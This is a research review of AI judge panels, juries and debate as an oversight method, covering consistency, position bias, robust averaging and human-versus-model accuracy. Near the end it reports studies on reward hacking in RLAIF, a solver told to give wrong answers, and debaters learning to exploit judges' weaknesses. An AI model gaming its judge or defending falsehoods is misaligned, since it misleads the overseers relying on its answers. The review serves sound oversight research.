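*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compares ChatEval, in which several copies of one model discuss the answers, with panels whose members vote separately. Its test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. The answers come from six models of very different ability in the easy set and from a single model in the hard set. A judge compares every pair of answers to a question in both orders, and the table gives the share of pairs on which its two verdicts conflict.

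| System | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three strong models | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Panel of those three | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Best of three weaker models | 13.3% | 41.5% |
| Panel of those three | 11.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-4B alone | 12.9% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with discussion | 33.4% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-30B alone | 18.0% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-30B with discussion | 26.1% | 51.8% |

Separate voting helped a little, and discussion worsened results in three of the four comparisons. The exception, Qwen3-30B on the hard set, depends on an unusually poor baseline. In the paper's main results, the same model alone contradicts itself on only 41.3% of the hard pairs, and compared with that figure, discussion worsened its results too.

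A second SAGE measure, the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, moved in the same direction in every comparison. Changing the number of rounds, the jurors' roles or the way they exchanged arguments didn't bring ChatEval back to the level of a model working alone.

SAGE measures a judge's consistency, not its accuracy. Consistency scores tracked accuracy closely across 13 models, but discussion could in principle make a judge both less consistent and more accurate. Having a model write its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair of answers may be a cheaper improvement than a panel. It reduced conflicting verdicts by 16.1%, more than either panel did.

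Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested whether discussion amplifies particular biases. A judge scored two answers, a critic responded with its own assessment, and the judge could then revise its scores. This exchange ran for three rounds. To measure position bias, the researchers ran the process again with the answers in the opposite order and counted how often the same answer won. The table shows some of their results on MT-Bench.

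| Judge | Critic | Before discussion | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 79.3% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | DeepSeek-V3 | 77.2% | 59.4% | 61.7% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen without position bias | 79.3% | 81.7% | 83.1% |

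Most of the fall happened in the first round, and further discussion rarely reversed it. Ma and colleagues found similar falls when they lengthened one answer, told the judge that most people preferred one answer, or asked it to reason through the task first. In the last row, discussion instead made the judge more consistent. The critic there was a Qwen model that they had modified so that the order of the answers couldn't affect it.

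The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, so some verdicts may have changed because the critic invented objections. Verdicts are also more likely to change by chance in a longer exchange, and the consistency rate counts such changes as bias. The results are therefore good evidence that this kind of discussion makes verdicts less stable, but weaker evidence that it strengthens each particular bias.

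Ma and colleagues also tested a safer way to combine opinions. Several models judged separately, and another model read their judgments, then chose one or wrote its own. Overall consistency was usually within about two percentage points of a single judge's. On a second dataset, GPT-4o-mini's consistency across orders rose from 79.3% to as much as 85.4% with four models contributing.

### Large shifts that discussion may not have caused

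Discussion seems far more useful in one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, which paired two judges for up to three rounds of rebuttal on LLMBar and compared accuracy after the first round and at the end. Pairing Qwen3-1.7B with a much stronger judge raised accuracy by 28.9 to 31.7 points. Pairing Qwen3-4B with GLM-5.1 raised it by 24.3 points, to 89.7%. Pairs from the same family and pairs of strong judges gained only 0.5 to 5.0 points.

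But Yang and colleagues don't credit these gains to the arguments, because their program recorded a vote even when it couldn't find a verdict in an output. In the first round it recorded a vote for answer A, and in later rounds it kept the previous verdict. They hadn't saved the original outputs or recorded which ones the program had failed to read, so they couldn't tell how many votes were real.

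Suppose the program can't read 30 of a weak judge's 100 first-round outputs and records a preset vote for answer A in each case. A is correct in half of them, so the preset votes score 15 out of 30. In the next round, the judge uses the required format and is correct in 24 of the 30 cases. Accuracy rises by nine percentage points even though no judge changed its answer.

The gains would be unimpressive even if every vote were real. GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0% on LLMBar, and its discussion with Qwen3-4B did no better. The weaker judge may have adopted the stronger one's verdicts. An organiser could get the same accuracy more cheaply by using GLM-5.1 alone.

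### Twelve jurors who rarely changed their votes

*12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) tested whether AI jurors persuade each other at all. The study recreated the jury in the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades eleven others to acquit a young man accused of murder. Each of twelve agents received the case file and a character from the film, with an occupation, prejudices and favourite arguments. The agents voted every twelve turns, and only a unanimous vote counted as a verdict. If three votes in a row brought no change, the discussion ended without a verdict.

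Ersoz ran GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout three times under each of three conditions. Seventeen of the 18 runs ended without a verdict, and one Llama jury acquitted. The table gives the average number of vote changes per run.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors start 11–1 for guilty, as in the film | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Jurors choose their own starting votes | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Jurors start 11–1, with an instruction to stay open-minded | 1.0 | 6.0 |

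Much of the deadlock results from the study's design. With 11 assigned votes for guilty and an average of one change per run, a majority rule would almost certainly have produced a conviction in GPT-4o's runs under those conditions. The study also instructed some jurors, through their personas, to be stubborn, and one to be "absolutely certain the boy is guilty", so a juror that refused to change its vote may have been following its instructions. The result is weak evidence of how often an ordinary panel, voting by majority, would fail to reach a verdict.

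The difference between the models is more interesting, but three runs per condition are too few to establish it firmly. Ersoz suggests that GPT-4o is rigid because it had heavier training on human feedback. But the two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI hasn't published the details of GPT-4o's training, as Ersoz acknowledges. Comparing versions of one model with more and less of this training would test his explanation.

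Ersoz's jurors seldom changed their votes, which seems to contradict Ma and colleagues' finding that judges' verdicts became less stable after one round of criticism. The instructions probably explain much of the difference, since Ersoz gave most of his jurors a position to defend, while Ma and colleagues told the judge to consider the critic's feedback and encouraged the critic to object. The number of changed votes does not show how carefully a juror or judge weighed the arguments in either study.

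If an organiser wants jurors to discuss a debate, each juror should vote privately first. Ersoz recommends checking whether the final votes match the first votes. If they nearly always match, the discussion adds cost but little benefit. If they often differ, the organiser needs debates with known answers to find out whether the discussion improved the votes.

### The case for panels

Even if most of this criticism is right, there are still reasons to prefer a panel to one judge. In SAGE, both panels were more consistent than their best members. An organiser often doesn't know which model will judge best on a new set of debates, and the leading judge changed within Yang and colleagues' results, so it is easy to pick the wrong one. A panel reduces the risk of relying on a very bad judge, even if it doesn't beat the best one.

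*Jury-on-Demand*, the system in *Who Judges the Judge?*, chooses jurors separately for each item. For each juror, a statistical model trained on human-scored examples predicts how likely that juror's score is to be close to a person's, using features of the text such as length, readability and topic. The system then selects the jurors with the highest predicted reliability for the item and weights their scores accordingly.

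The researchers tested the system, which had a pool of ten models, on summaries and on answers written from retrieved documents. Its ratings of whether answers stayed faithful to their documents had a correlation of 0.68 (Kendall's tau) with human scores. The best single judge reached 0.63, a simple average of all ten reached 0.58, and a fixed weighted average reached 0.65. Performance was best with about five to eight jurors and fell slightly with more, probably because the extra jurors were less reliable.

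Jury-on-Demand helps when it can predict which jurors are right, so it can't help when they are all wrong. It failed more often on long and complex answers, and the jurors it selected had lower predicted reliability in the cases it got wrong. Low predicted reliability could therefore serve as a warning to send a debate to human judges. Because the system picks jurors for their individual reliability, it may pick several that make the same mistakes. It also needs human scores for training, and what it learned from them only partly carried over to new subject areas.

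*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) addresses a different problem, a juror that fails badly. Such a juror might give every debate the same score, flatter a debater or refuse to judge. If the scoring scale has no limits, one failed juror can shift an ordinary average by any amount. RoPoLL uses a robust average instead, which Acharya and colleagues prove can tolerate failures in up to half the jury.

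The median is the simplest robust average. Suppose four jurors put the Proposition ahead by 10, 10, 15 and 20 points, and a faulty fifth puts the Opposition ahead by 95. The ordinary average favours the Opposition by 8 points, while the median favours the Proposition by 10.

Acharya and colleagues tested RoPoLL with 13 judges and deliberately corrupted some of their scores. With 30% corruption, three small judges using robust averaging outperformed the best single judge, which had about 18 times as many parameters as the three combined. Robust averaging matters most for panels that add up scores or confidence, because a faulty juror in a majority vote already has only one vote.

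Robust averaging, such as taking the median, doesn't correct errors that jurors share. If all five jurors overrate the Opposition by 20 points because they believed the same invented statistic, the median is also 20 points too high. D3's personas might make errors less similar, but its jurors share a model and a transcript that includes the judge's scores. Using jurors from different model families is a better start, but Yang and colleagues' results with mixed juries show that it isn't enough.

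Splitting the panel between the two reading orders and varying the wording of the instructions among jurors reduce the shared errors that order and wording cause. Neither method helps when every juror believes the same false claim. Correcting that error requires evidence from a source outside the panel, such as a search tool or a human expert.

An organiser can find out how much these changes help by measuring ρ on debates with known answers. Suppose two jurors are each wrong in 60 of 200 debates and both wrong in 40. Independent errors would coincide in 9% of debates, but these coincide in 20%, so ρ is (0.20 − 0.09)/0.21, or about 0.52. If new instructions leave each juror's accuracy unchanged but reduce the shared errors to 25 debates, ρ falls to about 0.17, and six jurors are equivalent to 3.3 independent votes, up from 1.7.

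### What organisers should record

Their own missing records led Yang and colleagues to publish a list of what every study with language-model judges should report.

| What to report | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|
| Number of valid cases, number with readable verdicts, and how ties count | Comparing judges on different cases |
| Share of outputs the program could read, and what it records otherwise | Mistaking a formatting failure for a change in accuracy |
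| Results with the order reversed and with padding added | Mistaking a preference for position or length for a difference in quality |
| ρ as well as the number of jurors | Overestimating the benefit of extra votes |
| Original outputs, whether the program could read them, and every round's verdict | Crediting discussion with changes that the software made |
| Tests that compare judges on the same cases, corrections for multiple tests, and margins of error | Treating chance differences as real |

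The organiser of a jury debate should also save the vote each juror cast before any discussion, the exact prompt, and the order in which that juror read the speeches.

When a juror's output is unreadable, the program should record a missing vote, then ask the juror again or leave the vote out. Recording a default vote instead can give one side an advantage. If 10% of a juror's outputs are unreadable and the program counts each as a vote for the Proposition, the Proposition gets 55% of that juror's votes when the debaters are equal, an advantage of about 35 Elo points unrelated to the debate.

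## Tests against correct answers and human judges

A jury can consistently choose the wrong side. Researchers measure how often this happens by running debates on questions with known answers, and the results depend heavily on what the judge knew before the debate.

### Debates about a text the judge has not read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues used Michael and colleagues' set-up, in which both debaters have read a science-fiction story and the judge sees only their arguments and quotations. Over three rounds, one model defended the correct answer and another the most tempting wrong answer. A program marked every quotation that matched the story word for word, and the researchers told the judge to trust only those.

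| What the judge had | Accuracy of people | Accuracy of model judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One model arguing for one answer (consultancy) | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

A model that read the story itself was right 92.5% of the time.

Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters of varying persuasiveness from four models, for example by having a model write several arguments and keeping the most persuasive one. They rated each debater by its win rate across debates in which the two sides also swapped answers, so the rating didn't require knowing which answer was correct. Then, using the answer key, they rated each debater separately on defending correct and incorrect answers. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. When each debater argued against a copy of itself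 on new questions, the judge was right more often if the debater had a high rating.

The correct answer's advantage (S in the vote model) grew as both debaters improved. But in consultancy, where only one advocate argues, judges were less accurate when the advocate was more persuasive.

This is the best evidence for treating a win as a sign of truth, but it comes from models from 2023 and 2024 and from debates with verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct, and the judge couldn't tell.

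### Why hidden information matters

Much of what these judges learned was the content of the story. A debater with the correct answer can usually find a passage that supports it, and because quotations are verified, its opponent can't invent one.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with a condition in which the judge read a case for each answer from models that couldn't see each other's arguments. The judge was right about as often in both, around 77% of the time. Either the debaters weren't refuting each other well, or the judge gained little from reading the refutations.

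A 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues included mathematics, coding and logic tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes debate's effects in such settings as weak or absent.

A judge who can already answer most questions has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to abandon. Suppose a debate leads judges to correct 40% of their wrong answers and abandon 5% of their right ones. At these rates, a judge who starts at 50% accuracy rises to 67.5%, but one who starts at 90% falls to 89.5%.

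Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions in which debate still helps a judge that has all the information. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for it. A critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

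Adding a critic to the proposer raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In one of those three, the gain was 7 points under a simpler prompt. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. It helped where it was better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad ones, and where the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

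Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, and the three that benefited were the most capable, so general ability could also explain the difference. Their critic could also agree with a correct solution. In an AI jury debate, one side has to attack it, so the condition they found may not apply there.

### People who start with the wrong belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can correct judges who already believe something false. They wrote ten pairs of specific statements, one true and one false, about each of ten scientific and technical subjects, including supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Each false statement fitted a false general belief. For instance, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will find it plausible that American policy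 in the 1970s went no further than exploratory research. In fact, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each of 100 pairs of statements, writing simultaneously for three rounds. The researchers made a second version of each transcript with the positions of the two sides swapped, for a total of 200 transcripts.

The researchers recruited about 690 people online and kept the responses of 507, about half of whom held the false general belief on their subject. Each person chose between the specific statements, read one debate or questioned a single advocate, and then chose again. Including similar numbers of people with true and false beliefs made it possible to measure how often a debate misleads people as well as how often it corrects them.

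Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). Of those who had been wrong, 35% switched to the right answer, and 11% of those who had been right switched to the wrong one. Among the 80 people who heard a single advocate, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

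The 16-point gain is probably larger than debate's true effect, because this group happened to start well below the others. Two more groups read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. The last row of the table pools all three groups and is calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | People | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged alone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
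| Later discussed it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Later discussed it with two language models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| All three | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |

Neither of the two added groups improved significantly on its own, but together, 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The gain of about ten points is smaller than the headline figure but is based on more than three times as many people.

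Prior beliefs still mattered after the debate. Among people who judged alone, those with the true general belief ended at 70% accuracy. Those with the false belief rose from 20% to 44%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit carried over to related questions. But the 95% interval runs from 49% to 67%, so these people may have learned nothing they could apply to a different question.

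People's judgments after a debate were more likely to be correct when they were more confident. Keeping only the judgments with a confidence of at least 85 raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but meant discarding almost three quarters of them. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern in their human judges, who were right 94% of the time on the two thirds of questions where they were most confident.

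### Model judges in the same debates

Carro and colleagues gave the transcripts to eight weaker language models. The table shows six of them, judging without any assigned belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
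| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

GPT-5.2 gave about 11 more correct verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4 about 12 fewer, but neither result is firmly established. Claude's decline isn't statistically significant, and GPT-5.2's gain is barely significant. GPT-5.2 read each debate in two orders, so its verdicts come in related pairs. The test used for single judges doesn't seem to account for this pairing, so the true p-value may be higher.

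The larger models gained so little because their accuracy was already high, probably because their training data included most of these facts. This doesn't explain the result for Gemma, which had plenty of room to improve but ended up no better than chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but not too weak to evaluate their arguments. The results from their human judges don't fully match that explanation, and people differ from models in more than ability.

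The researchers instructed each model judge to hold either the true or the false general belief, so that they could test judges with mistaken beliefs. Debate raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%, both significant gains, while the accuracy of the other three large models barely changed. When instructed to hold the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after.

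These figures are hard to interpret because the model was prompted both to answer from its assigned point of view and to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. If a model never changed its answer, the debate may not have persuaded it, or it may have been following the instruction to answer from its assigned point of view.

### Panels of people and panels of models

Carro and colleagues tested human voting by forming 72 groups of three afterwards from people who had read the same debate, rather than recruiting separate panels. The majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains from before to after the debate were significant (p = .028), and 65.3% was the highest accuracy in the human experiments.

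Most of that gain came from the debate rather than the voting. The 324 people were right 58.6% of the time on average. Under the jury theorem, a majority vote of three independent jurors with that accuracy would be right 62.8% of the time, which is almost exactly what the groups achieved. Weighting votes by confidence made two more of the 72 groups correct. Letting people discuss the debate in a chat room did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

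The model panels had three or seven jurors, each told which belief to hold, and the majority was always by one juror. Two panels judged each debate, one with a majority for the true belief and the other with a majority for the false one. The accuracy of a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 50.5% to 53.8% by majority vote and from 52.5% to 55.3% by weighted vote. Neither gain was significant, and panels of seven weren't significantly more accurate than panels of three.

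This design almost guarantees an accuracy near 50%, because jurors who follow their instructions will produce a wrong majority in half the panels. The experiment therefore shows that voting doesn't remove an error planted in most of the jurors, as expected when jurors' errors are correlated. It is weak evidence about panels whose jurors have no assigned beliefs.

Discussion had mixed effects. Requiring three copies of Claude to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = .022). In panels of seven with different models and personas, discussion without a required consensus raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006), the only significant gain for any model panel. However, those panels had scored 61.3% before reading the debate, so reading and discussing it raised their accuracy by only three percentage points overall. Carro and colleagues did not test simple voting with mixed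 panels, the obvious comparison.

The votes of minority jurors help to explain why discussion among identical models did no good. In panels of three Claude jurors with no required consensus, a juror in the minority changed its vote 25% of the time and a juror in the majority 8% of the time. Being right offered little protection:

| Panel | Minority jurors who gave up the right answer | Minority jurors who gave up the wrong answer |
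|---|---|---|
| Three identical models | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven identical models | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Carro and colleagues suggest that the first two rows may challenge the claim that refuting a lie is easier than lying. They also acknowledge that the jurors may have held the false beliefs more firmly than the true ones. The pattern reversed in mixed panels, but the difference between mixed and identical panels is statistically clear only with seven jurors. The mixed panels varied both models and personas, so either could explain the difference.

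### People with strong opinions about COVID-19

Few people have strong feelings about the subjects in Carro and colleagues' experiment. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a more contentious subject. They recruited 34 judges with mainstream views of COVID-19 and 34 who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges assessed claims, for example that cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim, citing both reliable and unreliable web sources, and the judge could question them between rounds.

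Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Accuracy barely changed with a single adviser, who argued for a wrong answer about half the time (61.4% to 60.0%). The paper's 15.2-point improvement for people with mainstream beliefs is the difference between their final accuracies under the two methods. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, and the rest of the difference arose because the single adviser lowered it.

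The comparison between the methods somewhat favours debate. All 68 people worked with the single adviser first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more carefully chosen. This doesn't affect the rise from 63.2% to 70.1%, except that less careful people might have gained less.

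The experiment was also a milder test of prior beliefs than you would expect from its subject. Before the debates, people with mainstream views judged 64% of the claims correctly and sceptics 62%, so their general views of the pandemic hardly affected their accuracy on specific claims. In Carro and colleagues' single-judge debates, the corresponding figures were 62% and 20%.

Rahman and colleagues also tested model judges. Without personas, GPT-4o was right in 69.8% of debates and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B in 70.7%, about the same as the human judges. GPT-4o did better when it took on the background and COVID-19 beliefs of a human participant, reaching 77.3% when the debaters didn't know the persona and 78.5% when they did. It isn't clear why a persona should improve accuracy on factual claims, and the gain may not carry over to other models.

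The researchers also tested a second subject, climate claims, using only AI models as judges. On both subjects, a lone advocate for the wrong answer sharply lowered the judges' accuracy, while a debate was less likely to mislead them. GPT-4o's accuracy after a debate still depended on whether the correct side spoke first. The order affected Qwen less, especially on the climate claims.

### How often models and people agree

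Rahman and colleagues compared the verdicts of people and models on the same claims, using the same debate method. Without a persona, GPT-4o agreed with the person 67.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. With a persona based on that person's background, it agreed 66.1% of the time. The personas had made GPT-4o more accurate but did not bring its verdicts closer to those of the people they described.

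People and GPT-4o agreed partly because both were usually right. If a person is right 70.1% of the time, GPT-4o is right 69.8% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree in 58% of cases. The remaining ten percentage points of agreement arose because they tended to be wrong about the same claims.

An agreement of 67.9% is close to the 70.1% that a judge who was always right would have reached with these people. On questions with known answers, accuracy is a better measure than agreement with people, because an excellent judge and one that copies human mistakes can get the same agreement score.

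Agreement also depends on whose verdict the model has to match. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4 matched the verdict of debate.org's audience in up to 86.2% of debates. That figure isn't comparable with Rahman and colleagues' results, because an audience's combined vote is a steadier target than one person's choice, and the uneven mix of winners in the debate.org sample raised the agreement expected by chance. The missing benchmark is how often two people agree about the same debate. A model that agrees with people 68% of the time is as good a substitute as another person if two people also agree 68% of the time, but not if they agree 85% of the time.

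### Training models to win

If persuasive debaters make judges more accurate, training models to win should too. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate after debates between fully trained models than after debates between versions that had completed only the first stage of training, supervised fine-tuning. The later stage rewarded winning and did not use the judge's accuracy. Models trained to argue without an opponent also became more skilled, but their judge became no more accurate.

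Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate could make the trained model itself more accurate. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the same model in a second role criticised the solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and its criticism and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure progress.

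On problems that the model hadn't trained on, peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of what the lack of a key had cost. Two points is a small gain. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic, whereas without one it later declined. Someone training a model on questions with no answer key can't see the peak and so can't stop there.

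They also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Giving the solver a rebuttal improved accuracy further under this judge, but not under the normal one. This fits the pattern that debate helps most when the judge can't work out the answer alone.

In one experiment on honesty, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong final answers, and at first it did. Training overrode the instruction. With the normal judge, the solver's peak accuracy was about as high as in the ordinary runs, with or without a critic. Apparently, solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a false answer. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because a prompt instruction is easier to override than a habit of deception learned in training.

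Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on easier mathematics problems and likewise found that the solver's accuracy rose. Trained debaters can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, so a rising win rate alone is not evidence of more truthful answers. All of these gains were on questions with a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues expect model judges to be worse at telling persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective questions.

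### Motions with no correct answer

The motion "Cities should make public transport free" involves checkable claims, such as how much of a city's transport revenue comes from fares. But two jurors can agree on every such fact and still vote for different sides, because one cares more about poor residents' access to jobs and the other about frequent service. A verdict can then show that the panel thought one side argued better under its instructions, but not that the panel found the right answer. Carro and colleagues excluded such questions from their experiment because a change of opinion wouldn't necessarily show better judgment.

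Human votes are the natural standard for who argued better. Policy arguments are meant for people, so persuading people is part of the skill being ranked. People are also less likely than another language model to share a juror's preference for a certain style. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the most similar test with known correct answers, human judges did better than model judges, although stronger models might have closed that gap since.

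The case against using human votes as a test is that they depend on who votes. In Carro and colleagues' single-judge debates, people who started with different beliefs ended 26 points apart in accuracy. On a motion without a correct answer, the same kind of difference would show up as a preference for one side. If people vote for the side they already favoured 75% of the time, however well the debaters argue, a crowd in which 60% support free transport will give the Proposition 55% of its votes (45 from supporters and 10 from opponents, out of 100). A crowd in which 40% support it will give the Proposition 45%, so the same debate will have a different winner.

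Human judges share some of the faults that organisers try to remove from AI juries. In the detective-story debates, they were right more often when the correct side spoke first, though the order may not have been the cause. The two law graduates in Suttle and Lillis's study often disagreed, so expertise doesn't guarantee agreement.

These are reasons to collect human votes more carefully, since replacing them with model votes would only hide the problem. An organiser can ask people for their opinion of the motion before the debate, then work out the vote share among supporters and among opponents and average the two equally. In the example, both crowds would then give the Proposition 50%. If the Proposition won 85% of the votes from people who already supported the motion and 35% from those who opposed it, the average would be 60%, which is better evidence that it argued well.

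With five human judges per debate, the organiser can measure how often one person's verdict matches the majority of the other four, leaving out ties, and use that rate as a fair target for the jury. The organiser then measures how often the jury matches the same majority. If the person matches it in 72% of debates and the jury in 75%, the jury predicts that group's votes about as well as one of its members does. The jury may do much worse at predicting the votes of judges from another country or of professional debate judges, and the organiser would need to collect those judges' votes to find out.
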